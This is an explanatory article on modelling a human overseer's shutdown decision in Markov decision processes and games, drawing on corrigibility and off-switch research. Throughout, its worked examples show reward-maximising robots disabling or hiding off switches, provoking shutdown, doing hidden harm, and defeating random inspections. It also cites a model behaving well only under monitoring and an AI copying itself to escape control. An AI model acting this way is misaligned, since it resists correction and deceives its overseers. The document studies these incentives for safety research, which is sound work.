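# Modelling a human's shutdown decision in a Markov decision process: the human as part of the environment or as a second player

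## Markov decision processes and where a human overseer fits in them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a single decision-maker that acts step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. Engineers use it for planning, and it underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and reward. Everything outside the decision-maker, including what people do, enters the model as probabilities. This rarely matters when the people are passers-by, but it matters a good deal when one of them can switch the machine off. A modeller can treat her as part of the environment, where she presses the switch with some probability, or as a second player who presses it for reasons of her own. The two models can lead to different conclusions about whether the machine does better to leave its switch alone.

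### An errand written as an MDP

Sutton and Barto (2018) build up the model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. A small example shows its parts. A robot has to fetch a cup of coffee, and a human supervisor has a switch that turns the robot off. "The press" refers to her act of switching it off, whatever the mechanism.

The agent is the robot's decision-making program. At each step it is in one of four states: Empty (no coffee yet), Loaded (coffee in hand), Delivered or Off. During the errand it can take two actions, go and wait. Choosing go in Empty fetches the coffee, and choosing go in Loaded delivers it. The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The reward at each step is 10 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. Suppose the press probability p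 is 0.2 at every step, and a press takes effect before the robot finishes its action. The whole model then fits in a table.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | go | Loaded | 0.8 | 0 |
| Empty | go | Off | 0.2 | 0 |
| Empty | wait | Empty | 0.8 | 0 |
| Empty | wait | Off | 0.2 | 0 |
| Loaded | go | Delivered | 0.8 | 10 |
| Loaded | go | Off | 0.2 | 0 |
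| Loaded | wait | Loaded | 0.8 | 0 |
| Loaded | wait | Off | 0.2 | 0 |
| Delivered | any | Delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Off | any | Off | 1 | 0 |

"Markov" means that the table's entries depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The textbook treats this as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. This takes some care when the model includes people. For example, if the supervisor tends to press after the second spill, the state has to include a count of spills.

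A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for nine tenths as much. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total of discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent follows the best possible policy afterwards, the action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

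Q(s, a) = Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. Each outcome's value is the reward for reaching the new state plus the discounted value of the best action there.

The errand is short enough to solve backwards. In Loaded, going earns 10 with probability 0.8, so Q(Loaded, go) = 8. Waiting keeps the robot in Loaded with probability 0.8 and delays the reward by one step, so its value is 0.8 × 0.9 × 8 = 5.76. In Empty, going is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 8 = 5.76 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 5.76, or about 4.15. The robot therefore goes in both states. Without the supervisor's switch, the errand would be worth 9 at the start, so the switch lowers the robot's expected reward by 3.24. The robot can't avoid this loss, because neither action changes p in this version.

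*Finite Markov Decision Processes* represents the end of a task as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields only zero reward. The off state is an absorbing state of this kind. Whether the press counts as a loss therefore depends on what the agent would have earned by carrying on. If we subtract 4 from the robot's reward at every step of the errand, whether or not the supervisor presses the switch, its highest expected return from Empty falls to −1.12. Being off, which yields 0, is then the better outcome, even though the supervisor and her switch have not changed.

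### The agent's boundary

Nothing in the table marks the 0.2 as a person. A loose plug would produce the same rows.

This follows from the textbook's convention that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how part of its environment works, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Even a robot's own motors and joints usually count as part of the environment, so a supervisor across the room certainly does. Another decision-making program can also be part of the environment, since the textbook allows one agent's high-level decisions to form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

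An MDP has one set of actions and one reward, both belonging to the agent, so any human must be modelled as part of the environment. The textbook's example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office already does this. One of the robot's actions is to wait for someone to bring it a can, and the model represents the people who do so only by an expected number of cans. If the robot searches on a low battery, it may run out of power and have to shut down until it is rescued. The model gives that shutdown a fixed probability and a reward of −3.

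Let h(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor presses the off switch when the robot takes action a in state s, and let T₀ be the transition function the robot would face without her. Then the probability of moving to Off is h(s, a), and the probability of any other next state s′ is (1 − h(s, a)) × T₀(s′ | s, a). As long as h stays fixed, this model includes everything about her that the robot needs to predict what happens next, but it leaves out why she presses. In the talk slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell calls it a single-actor model of monitoring, in which the "human decision is a part of the transition distribution". It can also be called the transition model of the human.

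A random shutdown decision can still depend on what the robot does. In the coffee errand h is 0.2 everywhere, but it could instead be 0.01 while the robot behaves and 0.9 once it starts throwing cups. The transition function can describe the human's responses to events in as much detail as the modeller chooses.

### Chance nodes and decision nodes

Influence diagrams make the alternatives easier to compare. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) follows the convention of drawing chance nodes as circles, decision nodes as squares and utility nodes as diamonds. Fixed probabilities determine the value of a chance node, and someone's choice determines the value of a decision node. A utility node holds the quantity a decision-maker tries to maximise.

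*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), which compares safety proposals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), draws the plain MDP as a repeating pattern. Each time step has a state, a square for the agent's action and a diamond for the reward. Solid arrows run from the state and the action to the next state. A dotted arrow from the state to the square shows that the agent knows the state when it chooses its action.

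The diagram can include the supervisor as a chance node, drawn as a circle at each step, that represents whether she presses the shutdown button. Arrows run into the circle from whatever affects her behaviour, and one arrow runs from it to the next state. A table of probabilities for the press is the model's full description of her, and she has no utility node (drawn as a diamond) of her own.

To model the human as a second player, the analyst replaces her circle with a decision node, drawn as a square in a second colour. A square has no table of probabilities, so the analyst has to work out what she will do. This requires dotted arrows to her square from the things she can see, and a diamond for what she wants. Often the important feature is a missing arrow. Suppose a circle stands for how much she wants the coffee, and it has a dotted arrow to her square but none to the robot's. She then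 knows how much she wants the coffee, and the robot does not. Mishra and colleagues use the same device for a firm that sees a job applicant's education but not whether the applicant is hard-working. The human and the robot may also share a diamond. In one of the proposals that Everitt and colleagues draw, both pursue the same rewards, but only the human knows what those rewards are.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) gives the general definition of these multi-agent influence diagrams. With two squares in different colours, the problem is a game, which *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) defines as a model of several decision-makers who each pursue their own objectives while taking account of what the others may choose. A player's best response is a policy that gives them at least as much expected utility as any other, with everyone else's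 policy held fixed. When all the players' policies are best responses to each other, they form a Nash equilibrium. Solving the coffee MDP means finding the robot's best response to a supervisor whose policy is fixed. In a game, her policy has to be solved for too, and it can change when the robot's does.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent does not see the full state and acts on a belief about it, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. The hidden part of the state can include the supervisor's wishes. The supervisor then has private knowledge but is still modelled as a chance node, so hidden information alone does not make her a player.

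*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes, roughly, that a human counts as an agent if she would change her policy if her actions affected the world differently. If somebody rewired the off switch so that it made the robot hurry, a supervisor who wanted the robot to stop would no longer press it once she found out. A chance node with a fixed probability of 0.2 would carry on as before unless the modeller changed the number. The paper warns that modellers often assume a diagram without much justification, and that mistakes in it can carry over into the safety analysis.

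Modelling the human as a chance node can be a deliberate choice. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) study an AI system that may or may not obey a shutdown request. They treat the human's request as a fixed part of the model because their subject is the agent's decision problem. One benefit is that the human can follow any policy, however foolish. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a two-player model of a robot that can disable its own off switch, requires a human who is at least approximately rational. The two papers disagree less than they may seem to, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to a much cruder chance node, one where the probability of a press doesn't depend on how good or bad the robot's plan is for the human.

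### The shutdown problem as posed in 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the problem its usual form in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they take shutdown as the simplest case. They point out that a simple program is easy to stop with a button. The difficulty arises when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building another agent without a button.

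Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a second action, and shutting down is among its options. The programmers have written one utility function for the ordinary task, which they do not fully trust, and another that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine the two into a single function that meets five conditions:

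1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the button is pressed.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives no incentive to cause the press, whether the agent does so itself or gets someone else to.
4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues the ordinary task.

An agent that shuts down immediately and stays off trivially meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five.

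In the 2015 model, the probability that the programmers press the button depends on the agent's first action, so the programmers are part of the transition model rather than players. Pressing the button only sends a signal, and the agent still has to act on it, whereas pressing the coffee robot's button cuts the power. To model such a signal in the coffee errand, one would add a state called Pressed, with "stop" and "ignore" as its actions. Carey and Everitt use separate nodes for the human's request, the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself, which lets them represent a pulled plug, a disobedient agent, and an agent that tries to obey but has already built a subagent that will not stop.

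### Idealised agents and trained ones

A "reward-maximising" agent is an idealised one that has solved the Bellman equation. According to the textbook, an exact solution requires accurate knowledge of the environment, enough computing power and a state with the Markov property, and at least one of these is usually missing. The program TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon exceptionally well, but it may choose badly in a large fraction of the game's 10²⁰ or so states, because learning concentrates on the positions that come up often. Similarly, if supervisors hardly ever pressed an off switch during training, the calculation above might be a poor guide to how the trained system behaves around it.

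Everitt and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction" when its policy was trained in advance, because the policy then runs with frozen parameters and receives no reward signal. They still include utility in the model because such an agent acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training, so its incentives can predict its behaviour. The accuracy of these predictions has to be tested for each system, and some learning algorithms depart from reward maximisation in how they handle a human's interruption.

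## One decision: a shutdown that happens with a fixed probability

The smallest version of the shutdown problem has a single decision. Hadfield-Menell presented it in 2016 at a colloquium series hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute. According to the abstract in MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on preference specification* (2016), the aim was to design an agent that is both corrigible and functional, meaning able to perform non-trivial tasks. In this model, it is hard for a designer to get both properties just by choosing the robot's reward.

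### Three actions and their values

The robot has a task it could do and a working off switch. Hadfield-Menell gives it three actions:

- **Leave:** the robot starts on the task and leaves the switch alone. With probability p the human switches it off first, and otherwise it finishes.
- **Disable:** the robot disables the switch and then finishes the task for certain.
- **Self-shutdown:** the robot turns itself off.

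These lead to only two outcomes. The designer fixes a reward R_act for finishing the task and a reward R_off for being off, and R_off is the same whoever turned the robot off. There are no later steps to discount, so the action values are short:

Q(leave) = p × R_off + (1 − p) × R_act

Q(disable) = R_act

Q(self-shutdown) = R_off

Suppose the finished task is worth 10 and the press probability is 0.3. The best action then depends on the value the designer chose for R_off.

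| R_off | Leave | Disable | Self-shutdown | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | Disable |
| 12 | 10.6 | 10 | 12 | Self-shutdown |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | All three tie |

When R_off is 0, the switch lowers the robot's expected reward by 3, so the robot gains 3 by disabling it, even though the designer has not rewarded it for staying on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that a robot otherwise indifferent between life and death still has to avoid death if death would stop it from reaching its goal. When R_off is 12, being off gives the robot more reward than working, so it gets itself switched off instead of waiting for the human to do it.

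The coffee robot in the earlier errand could not change p. This robot can choose between three probabilities of ending up off: 0 if it disables the switch, 0.3 if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 if it shuts itself down. Its expected reward is a straight-line function of that probability, so the reward is highest at 0 or 1, and leaving the switch alone is never better than both of the other choices.

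### Why leaving the switch alone never comes out ahead

To prove this, let M be the larger of R_act and R_off, which is the value of the better of the other two actions. Neither reward exceeds M, so p × R_off is at most p × M, and (1 − p) × R_act is at most (1 − p) × M. Adding these inequalities gives Q(leave) ≤ M.

The value of leaving the switch alone equals M in three cases: the two rewards are the same; the human is certain not to press (p = 0) and finishing the task is worth at least as much as being off; or she is certain to press (p = 1) and being off is worth at least as much as finishing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same argument in *The Off-Switch Game*, with the value of being off set to 0. In their paper, p is the chance that the human lets the robot go ahead, so a p of 0.3 here is a p of 0.7 there.

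In the talk, Hadfield-Menell writes the designer's two aims as constraints. Corrigibility requires Q(leave) ≥ Q(disable), and functionality requires Q(leave) ≥ Q(self-shutdown). Substituting the values above gives the margin by which leaving the switch alone beats each alternative:

Q(leave) − Q(disable) = p × (R_off − R_act)

Q(leave) − Q(self-shutdown) = (1 − p) × (R_act − R_off)

If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the corrigibility margin is positive only when R_off is larger than R_act, and the functionality margin is positive only when R_off is smaller, so no fixed pair of rewards makes both positive. With R_off at 0 the margins are −3 and 7, and with R_off at 12 they are 0.6 and −1.4. At best, the designer can set the rewards equal, which makes both margins 0.

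A tie provides only weak safety, because the robot neither gains nor loses by disabling its switch and the model does not settle which it will do. The tie is easy to break. If the task turns out to be worth 10.5 and R_off is still 10, leaving the switch alone is worth 10.35 and disabling it is worth 10.5. The abstract in MIRI's post describes indifference as the only safe and useful option of the three, but also as a strong condition to put on an agent's incentives. A later section covers methods that adjust the objective to keep the two values equal.

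According to Hadfield-Menell, the difficulty is that the designer needs an off switch because she doesn't yet know whether she will want the robot to continue, but a reward defined on outcomes makes her rank "off" and "finished" in advance. The robot then acts on that ranking even if she later changes her mind.

### When disabling the switch costs something

So far, the model has included no penalty for disabling the switch. In practice, disabling it would take time or energy, or risk some damage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention such a penalty as an extension for future work, although Soares and colleagues had already included one in a theorem in 2015.

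Let c be the cost, in the same units as the reward, so that Q(disable) becomes R_act − c. Disabling now beats leaving the switch alone only if

c < p × (R_act − R_off)

The right-hand side is what the switch costs the robot on average. With R_off at 0 that is 3, so the robot would disable the switch for any cost below 3. The inequality can be rearranged to show which values of R_off make leaving the switch alone strictly the best of the three actions:

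R_act − c/p < R_off < R_act

With c = 1, this band runs from about 6.67 to 10. If R_off = 7, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.1, disabling it is worth 9 and self-shutdown is worth 7, so both of the talk's constraints hold strictly. The impossibility result therefore depends on interference not reducing the agent's reward. Even a small reduction gives the designer a range of acceptable rewards instead of a single point.

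The lower edge of the band agrees with a theorem by Soares and colleagues. They show that if the payoff for shutting down is below a certain threshold, the agent will accept a worse result on its task to make a press less likely. With this example's numbers, their formula gives a threshold of 6.67. The theorem also covers interference that reduces the chance of a press without removing it. Suppose the robot can hide the switch behind a plant, which lowers p from 0.3 to 0.1 but also lowers the payoff for finishing the task by 1. As in their model, the payoff for shutting down stays the same. The threshold is then 5.5, so hiding the switch is worthwhile for a smaller range of shutdown payoffs than disabling it.

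Half-measures can still be harmful, because the robot may give up little reward by using them. If hiding the switch reduces the reward for staying on by only 0.2, the threshold for R_off rises to 9.1. At R_off = 7, hiding the switch is then worth 0.9 × 9.8 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.52, compared with 9.1 for leaving it alone. An engineer who welds a steel plate over the switch's wiring makes one method harder, but the acceptable band for R_off depends on whichever method gives the robot the highest expected reward.

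The upper edge likewise moves if the agent incurs a penalty for shutting itself down early. With a penalty of 1, leaving the switch alone is better than self-shutdown until R_off reaches about 11.43. Soares and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an agent that incurs a penalty for making a press more likely. They also note that when the penalty for manipulation is large, a shutdown payoff fairly close to the exact tie may be good enough, but that it has to be closer when the penalty is smaller.

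A penalty for disabling the switch protects it only if, as the inequality shows, the penalty exceeds the press probability multiplied by the reward at stake, and both of these can grow. At R_off = 7 and p = 0.3, any penalty above 0.9 is enough. If p rises to 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 2.7. This is awkward, because a robot has the most to gain by disabling the switch when its plan is almost certain to alarm its supervisor. The relevant p is the robot's own estimate, so a supervisor who seldom intervenes can't rely on her record if the robot predicts that she will intervene this time.

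The cost needed also depends on the reward at stake. If the task is worth 1,000 and being off is worth 700, the cost has to exceed 90 at the original press probability. A fixed cost that is high enough for fetching coffee may be too low for a larger job.

For this reason, Thornley (2024) argues in *The shutdown problem* that we can't rely on what agents would lose by interfering to keep powerful ones under control. One of the paper's examples is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. If it is even modestly patient, it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it would give up the 50 and spend the effort on preventing a shutdown if that let it discover the 101. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful. Thornley considers training agents to be impatient and finds the idea promising, but it leaves open whether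 people can make sure that interfering always requires an agent to give up more than it is willing to. The one-decision model can't answer that, but it does show that an engineer would have to bound the press probability, the stake and the least an agent must give up to interfere effectively.

### Penalising particular actions

Hadfield-Menell considers adding a penalty for self-initiated shutdown. The designer first sets R_off above R_act, so that the robot has no reason to disable its switch, and then makes the penalty large enough that the robot has no reason to turn itself off. When R_off is 12, self-shutdown without a penalty yields 1.4 more than leaving the switch alone, so the penalty must exceed 1.4. With a penalty of 3, the robot gets 10.6 for leaving the switch alone, 10 for disabling it and 9 for turning itself off.

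This works because the reward now depends on who turns the robot off. The robot gets 12 if the human does it and 9 if it turns itself off. The averaging argument no longer applies because it relies on R_off having a single value.

The robot still does better if the human presses the switch than if it finishes its task. Suppose it can spill a little coffee on purpose, which reduces the value of the finished task to 9.5 but raises the press probability to 0.9. Spilling the coffee is worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 11.75, more than any of the three original actions. The designer can add spilling to the list of penalised actions, but then she has to anticipate the robot's next provocation. Hadfield-Menell objects to the repair because it needs this blacklist of bad actions. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot press its own button, but would gain a lot from a press, might do deliberate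 harm to persuade its programmers to press it.

A designer could instead leave R_off below R_act and penalise the robot for disabling the switch. In the model, this penalty adds to c. It has the same weakness when the stakes are high, and it again depends on a complete list.

Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection to penalties of this kind. An agent with a penalty for deception still has a reason to influence what its programmers believe, so it will look for methods that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They think the designer has already made a mistake by building a system that runs such a search, even if she expects the search to fail. They compare adding the penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heater.

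Thornley discusses the equivalent repair for a trained system, in which developers reward the agent for letting a human reach the button and hope that it learns a general aversion to interfering. The agent may instead learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training. It could interfere by physically blocking the button, giving misleading arguments, making threats, building a decoy button or enlisting another agent. Even a suitably general aversion could be too weak if the agent came across an unusually valuable opportunity after deployment. Thornley's argument depends on how little anyone can currently verify about what a system has learned, and it does not show that such training must fail.

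*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, February 2026) develops the penalty idea much further. The agent's objective is a weighted sum of five parts, and ordinary task reward has the smallest weight. The part with the largest weight gives +1 when the agent waits for the human's decision and −1 when it bypasses her or shuts itself off. Nayebi assumes that the task reward lies between −B and B, and proves that if the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits for the human.

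In a simplified version with only the waiting reward and the task reward, the waiting reward needs a weight above B if the task reward has weight 1. With B = 10 and a waiting weight of 11, the example with R_off = 0 gives 7 + 11 = 18 for leaving the switch alone, 10 − 11 = −1 for disabling it and 0 − 11 = −11 for self-shutdown. The penalty for not waiting is large enough for the worst case, so leaving the switch alone scores highest at any press probability. The averaging argument doesn't apply because the agent is rewarded for waiting itself as well as for the outcome.

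Nayebi's scheme also relies less on a blacklist. Another part of the objective compares the chance that the switch would work after the agent's move with the chance that it would work if the agent had done nothing, and penalises any difference. Hiding the switch behind a plant would be penalised even if no designer had thought of it, provided the agent correctly predicts that the human won't find the switch. The scheme still needs a reliable bound on the task reward and a correct measure of whether the switch works, and the proof assumes the agent has both. The proof also assumes a game with three possible moves, in which the designer already knows which one bypasses the human.

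### Giving the robot a false belief about shutdown

The talk's other repair changes the robot's beliefs instead of its rewards. The designer ensures the robot believes that shutdown is deterministic and will happen at the right time, so during the task it believes p is 0.

If p is 0, leaving the switch alone and disabling it are both worth 10, so any penalty for disabling it makes leaving it alone the better choice. In terms of the earlier inequality, the expected loss from shutdown is zero, so the robot won't accept any penalty to prevent it. Even a very low R_off gives the robot no reason to interfere.

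Hadfield-Menell argues that this belief is a problem whether it is true or false. If it is true, shutdown always comes at the right moment, so a timer could trigger it, and the human has no decision to make and no need for a switch. If it is false, the designer has deliberately given the robot an incorrect model of the world.

A false belief that p is 0 protects the switch, but it also makes the robot ignore the consequences of being shut down. Suppose the robot can carry the coffee by the stairs or by the lift. The stairs are quicker and earn 10, but a robot that loses power there falls, which earns −20. The lift earns 9, or 0 if the robot loses power. A robot that believes p is 0 takes the stairs. If p is actually 0.3, the stairs are worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 and the lift is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. Soares and colleagues report a similar fault in some indifference methods, which make an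 agent act as though the button will never be pressed and so accept bad gambles.

The belief may also be hard to maintain. A robot that learns from experience will notice that it has been restarted, or that the robot next to it has stopped. Its designer would have to stop it from learning about this one part of its surroundings while it learns about everything else.

### Why the press looks like lightning

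Suppose there is no supervisor, and a thunderstorm has a 0.3 chance of knocking out the robot's power before it finishes. Fitting a surge protector reduces the reward by 1. With R_off at 0, the expected reward is 7 without the protector and 10 − 1 = 9 with it. The robot should fit the protector, and its owner would probably be pleased.

These calculations are the same as those for disabling an off switch when doing so reduces the robot's reward by 1. As in the coffee errand, the model does not represent the press as a person's judgement that the robot should stop. Hadfield-Menell calls this the key issue, because the robot would need to evaluate shutdown differently when the human carries it out.

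Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the comparison with lightning explicitly when they analyse a robot whose uncertainty about its plan's value follows a normal distribution. Their formula for the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone subtracts the size of the plan's average value times the probability that the human overrules the robot. They interpret this term as the loss the robot would expect if the switch were pressed by a random event unrelated to the plan's value, such as a lightning strike. For an average value of 10 and a probability of 0.3, the loss is 3, which is the gap between 7 and 10 in the first row of the table.

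Making the robot unsure about its reward does not by itself give it a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 30 or −10, so its average value is still 10. If the human presses the switch with probability 0.3 in both cases, leaving it alone is still worth 7 and disabling it is still worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent in an MDP can replace an uncertain reward with its average and behave the same way, as long as it cannot learn more about that reward.

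Letting p depend on what the robot does, as the transition function allows, does not change the result either, because each plan still has a single value of p and the averaging argument holds for every value. The result changes only when the robot is unsure whether its plan is good and the human is more likely to press if the plan is bad, because the press then carries information that the robot lacks.

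## Many decisions: when the agent's behaviour changes the chance of shutdown

In the one-decision model, the human has a single chance to press the switch. If the robot works for months, she can press it at any step, and if she does, the robot loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The robot's behaviour can also make her more or less likely to press it.

### Shutdown risk works like extra discounting

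Suppose the robot earns a reward r at every step, and after each step the human presses with probability p. Being off yields 0 for ever. (In the coffee errand the press came before the reward. Putting it afterwards simplifies the formula and hardly changes the numbers.) If V is the value of carrying on, the robot earns r now and, with probability 1 − p, is in the same position one step later:

V = r + γ(1 − p)V, so V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

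With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, small press probabilities have large effects.

| Press probability p | γ(1 − p) | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | about 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.9405 | about 17 |

The press probability p affects the robot's plans only through the product γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.99, a robot with a 1% risk of shutdown at each step plans exactly like a robot with no off switch and a discount factor of 0.9801. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) describe this equivalence for any random ending that has the same probability at every step and does not depend on the agent's actions. One of their examples is someone shutting down a robot.

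The risk of shutdown makes the robot favour earlier rewards even if it can't affect the switch. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 now or 3 after twenty steps. If p is 0, it should wait, because the later reward is worth about 2.45 now. If p is 0.05, the later reward is worth only 0.88, so the robot should take the 1.

Suppose the robot can remove a 1% risk for good by working on the switch for n steps, during which it earns nothing and the human may still press. The plan is worth 0.9801ⁿ × 100, because the robot collects the 100 only if it is still running at the end. This exceeds the value of carrying on, about 50, for any n up to 34. A press probability of 0.01 therefore justifies giving up about half of the reward at stake when it applies at every step, compared with at most 1% in the one-decision model.

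Raising p to 0.05 increases the gain from removing the risk, but the longest worthwhile job shrinks to 29 steps because the human will probably press the button before the robot finishes.

### Deterrence and concealment

Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single discount factor may be inaccurate when the chance of termination depends on states or actions. A human supervisor's presses usually do. Using h(s, a) for the press probability and T₀ for the transitions without her, as in the coffee errand, the value of a state becomes

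V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − h(s, a)) × Σ over s′ of T₀(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Each action now has its own discount factor, γ(1 − h(s, a)). *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gives a more general framework in which the discount can vary with each transition.

Suppose the robot can work in three ways and gets more reward by doing some harm than by working acceptably. Each value below assumes that it works the same way throughout.

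| Course | Reward per step | Press probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable conduct | 0.6 | 0 | 60 |
| Harm in the open | 1 | 0.05 | about 17 |
| Harm the human does not notice | 0.9 | 0.001 | about 82 |

If the robot can't hide what it does, it should behave acceptably, because the threat of shutdown deters it from open harm. The human needn't be very strict, since any probability above about 0.7% per step of pressing the button is enough.

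The deterrent depends on the robot's patience. With γ = 0.9, acceptable conduct is worth 6 and open harm about 6.9, so the robot chooses open harm for its higher reward and accepts the risk of shutdown. Thornley argues that patient agents will give up more to avoid a shutdown. This can be useful, because they will also give up more reward to behave well.

The robot is deterred by the difference its conduct makes to p, so false alarms weaken the deterrent too. If a nervous supervisor presses with probability 0.05 whatever the robot does, acceptable conduct is worth only about 10, and open harm is again the better choice.

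Hidden harm has a higher value for the robot than either alternative. The human would object just as strongly if she knew about it, but she doesn't, so she rarely presses the switch. The formula doesn't include the reason p is low. A robot could lower p by doing the job properly, falsifying its reports, working when the supervisor is at lunch or cutting the wire to the switch. If these give it the same reward and the same press probability, they have the same value. So seeing the robot behave well under observation isn't enough for a designer to tell whether it would behave well unobserved.

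*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem, with a penalty in place of a shutdown. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and a shortcut runs over a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on the tile reduces the agent's reward by 30, but only when the supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to take the long way round every time, but a reward-maximising agent takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away.

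*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes a more serious version. A language model expects its designers to shut it down for bad behaviour, so it produces what they want to see until it can copy itself to a server they don't control. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence of the general pattern. The researchers deliberately gave a model certain goals, told it that breaches could halt its deployment, and trained it only under monitoring. It came to comply far more when watched than when unwatched, while control models mostly did not.

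Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections, which would give the agent a constant reason to behave as if the supervisor were there. In the example, hidden harm is worth less to the robot than acceptable conduct once the probability of a press exceeds about 0.005 per step. A surprise inspection every 200 steps on average, added to the existing risk, would reduce the value of hidden harm to about 56, below the 60 for acceptable conduct. This assumes that every inspection finds the harm and leads to a press. If the robot can arrange for half of them to find nothing, hidden harm is worth about 67 and is again the best choice, so the robot has a reason to defeat the inspections.

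### When the robot gains from a press

If we subtract 1.1 from the reward for each of the three courses and leave the reward for being off at 0, every step of work has a negative reward.

| Course | Reward per step | Press probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable conduct | −0.5 | 0 | −50 |
| Harm in the open | −0.1 | 0.05 | about −1.7 |
| Harm the human does not notice | −0.2 | 0.001 | about −18 |

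The robot's best course is now to do harm where its supervisor can see it, because that is the quickest way to get switched off. If it could switch itself off at once, it would do that instead, which has a value of 0. As in the coffee errand, only the zero point of the reward has moved, so the three courses still differ by the same amounts of reward per step.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

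In their framework, the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the chance of death. They prove that the agent makes the same decisions as it would if death were an absorbing state with zero reward. The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, even though no one specified that value in the model.

The same hidden zero causes problems in practice in imitation learning, where a program learns from demonstrations, often by inferring a reward from them. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such programs, many implementations wrongly assign a value of zero to states that end an episode. Two of its tests use an MDP with three states, in which the agent can either keep moving between two of them or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. A program biased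 towards staying alive does well in the first and badly in the second, whatever it has learned from the demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias and its opposite termination bias, and traces both to the hidden zero.

A modeller can avoid the accident by giving the off state an explicit reward, r_off, at every step after the press. The value of carrying on is then

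V = r_off / (1 − γ) + (r − r_off) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The left-hand term is what the robot would get if it were off from the start. The right-hand term is what it gains or loses by running until the press. A lower press probability therefore raises V if r is larger than r_off and reduces V if r is smaller. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates Thornley's theorem in similar terms, describing agents as averse to shutdown or seeking it depending on which outcome they prefer.

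Zero therefore has no special meaning on the reward scale. If the designer also subtracts 1.1 from r_off, every value in the original table falls by 110 and hidden harm is best again, followed by acceptable conduct. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) uses a related remedy in imitation learning: the program learns a reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming one. Leike and colleagues' off-switch gridworld also has an explicit reward after an interruption. The agent loses 1 at every step, even after an interruption freezes it in place, so it gains nothing by being stopped. On the direct route to a goal worth 50, it is interrupted half the time, so it earns the most reward on average by making a detour to a button that disables the interruption mechanism.

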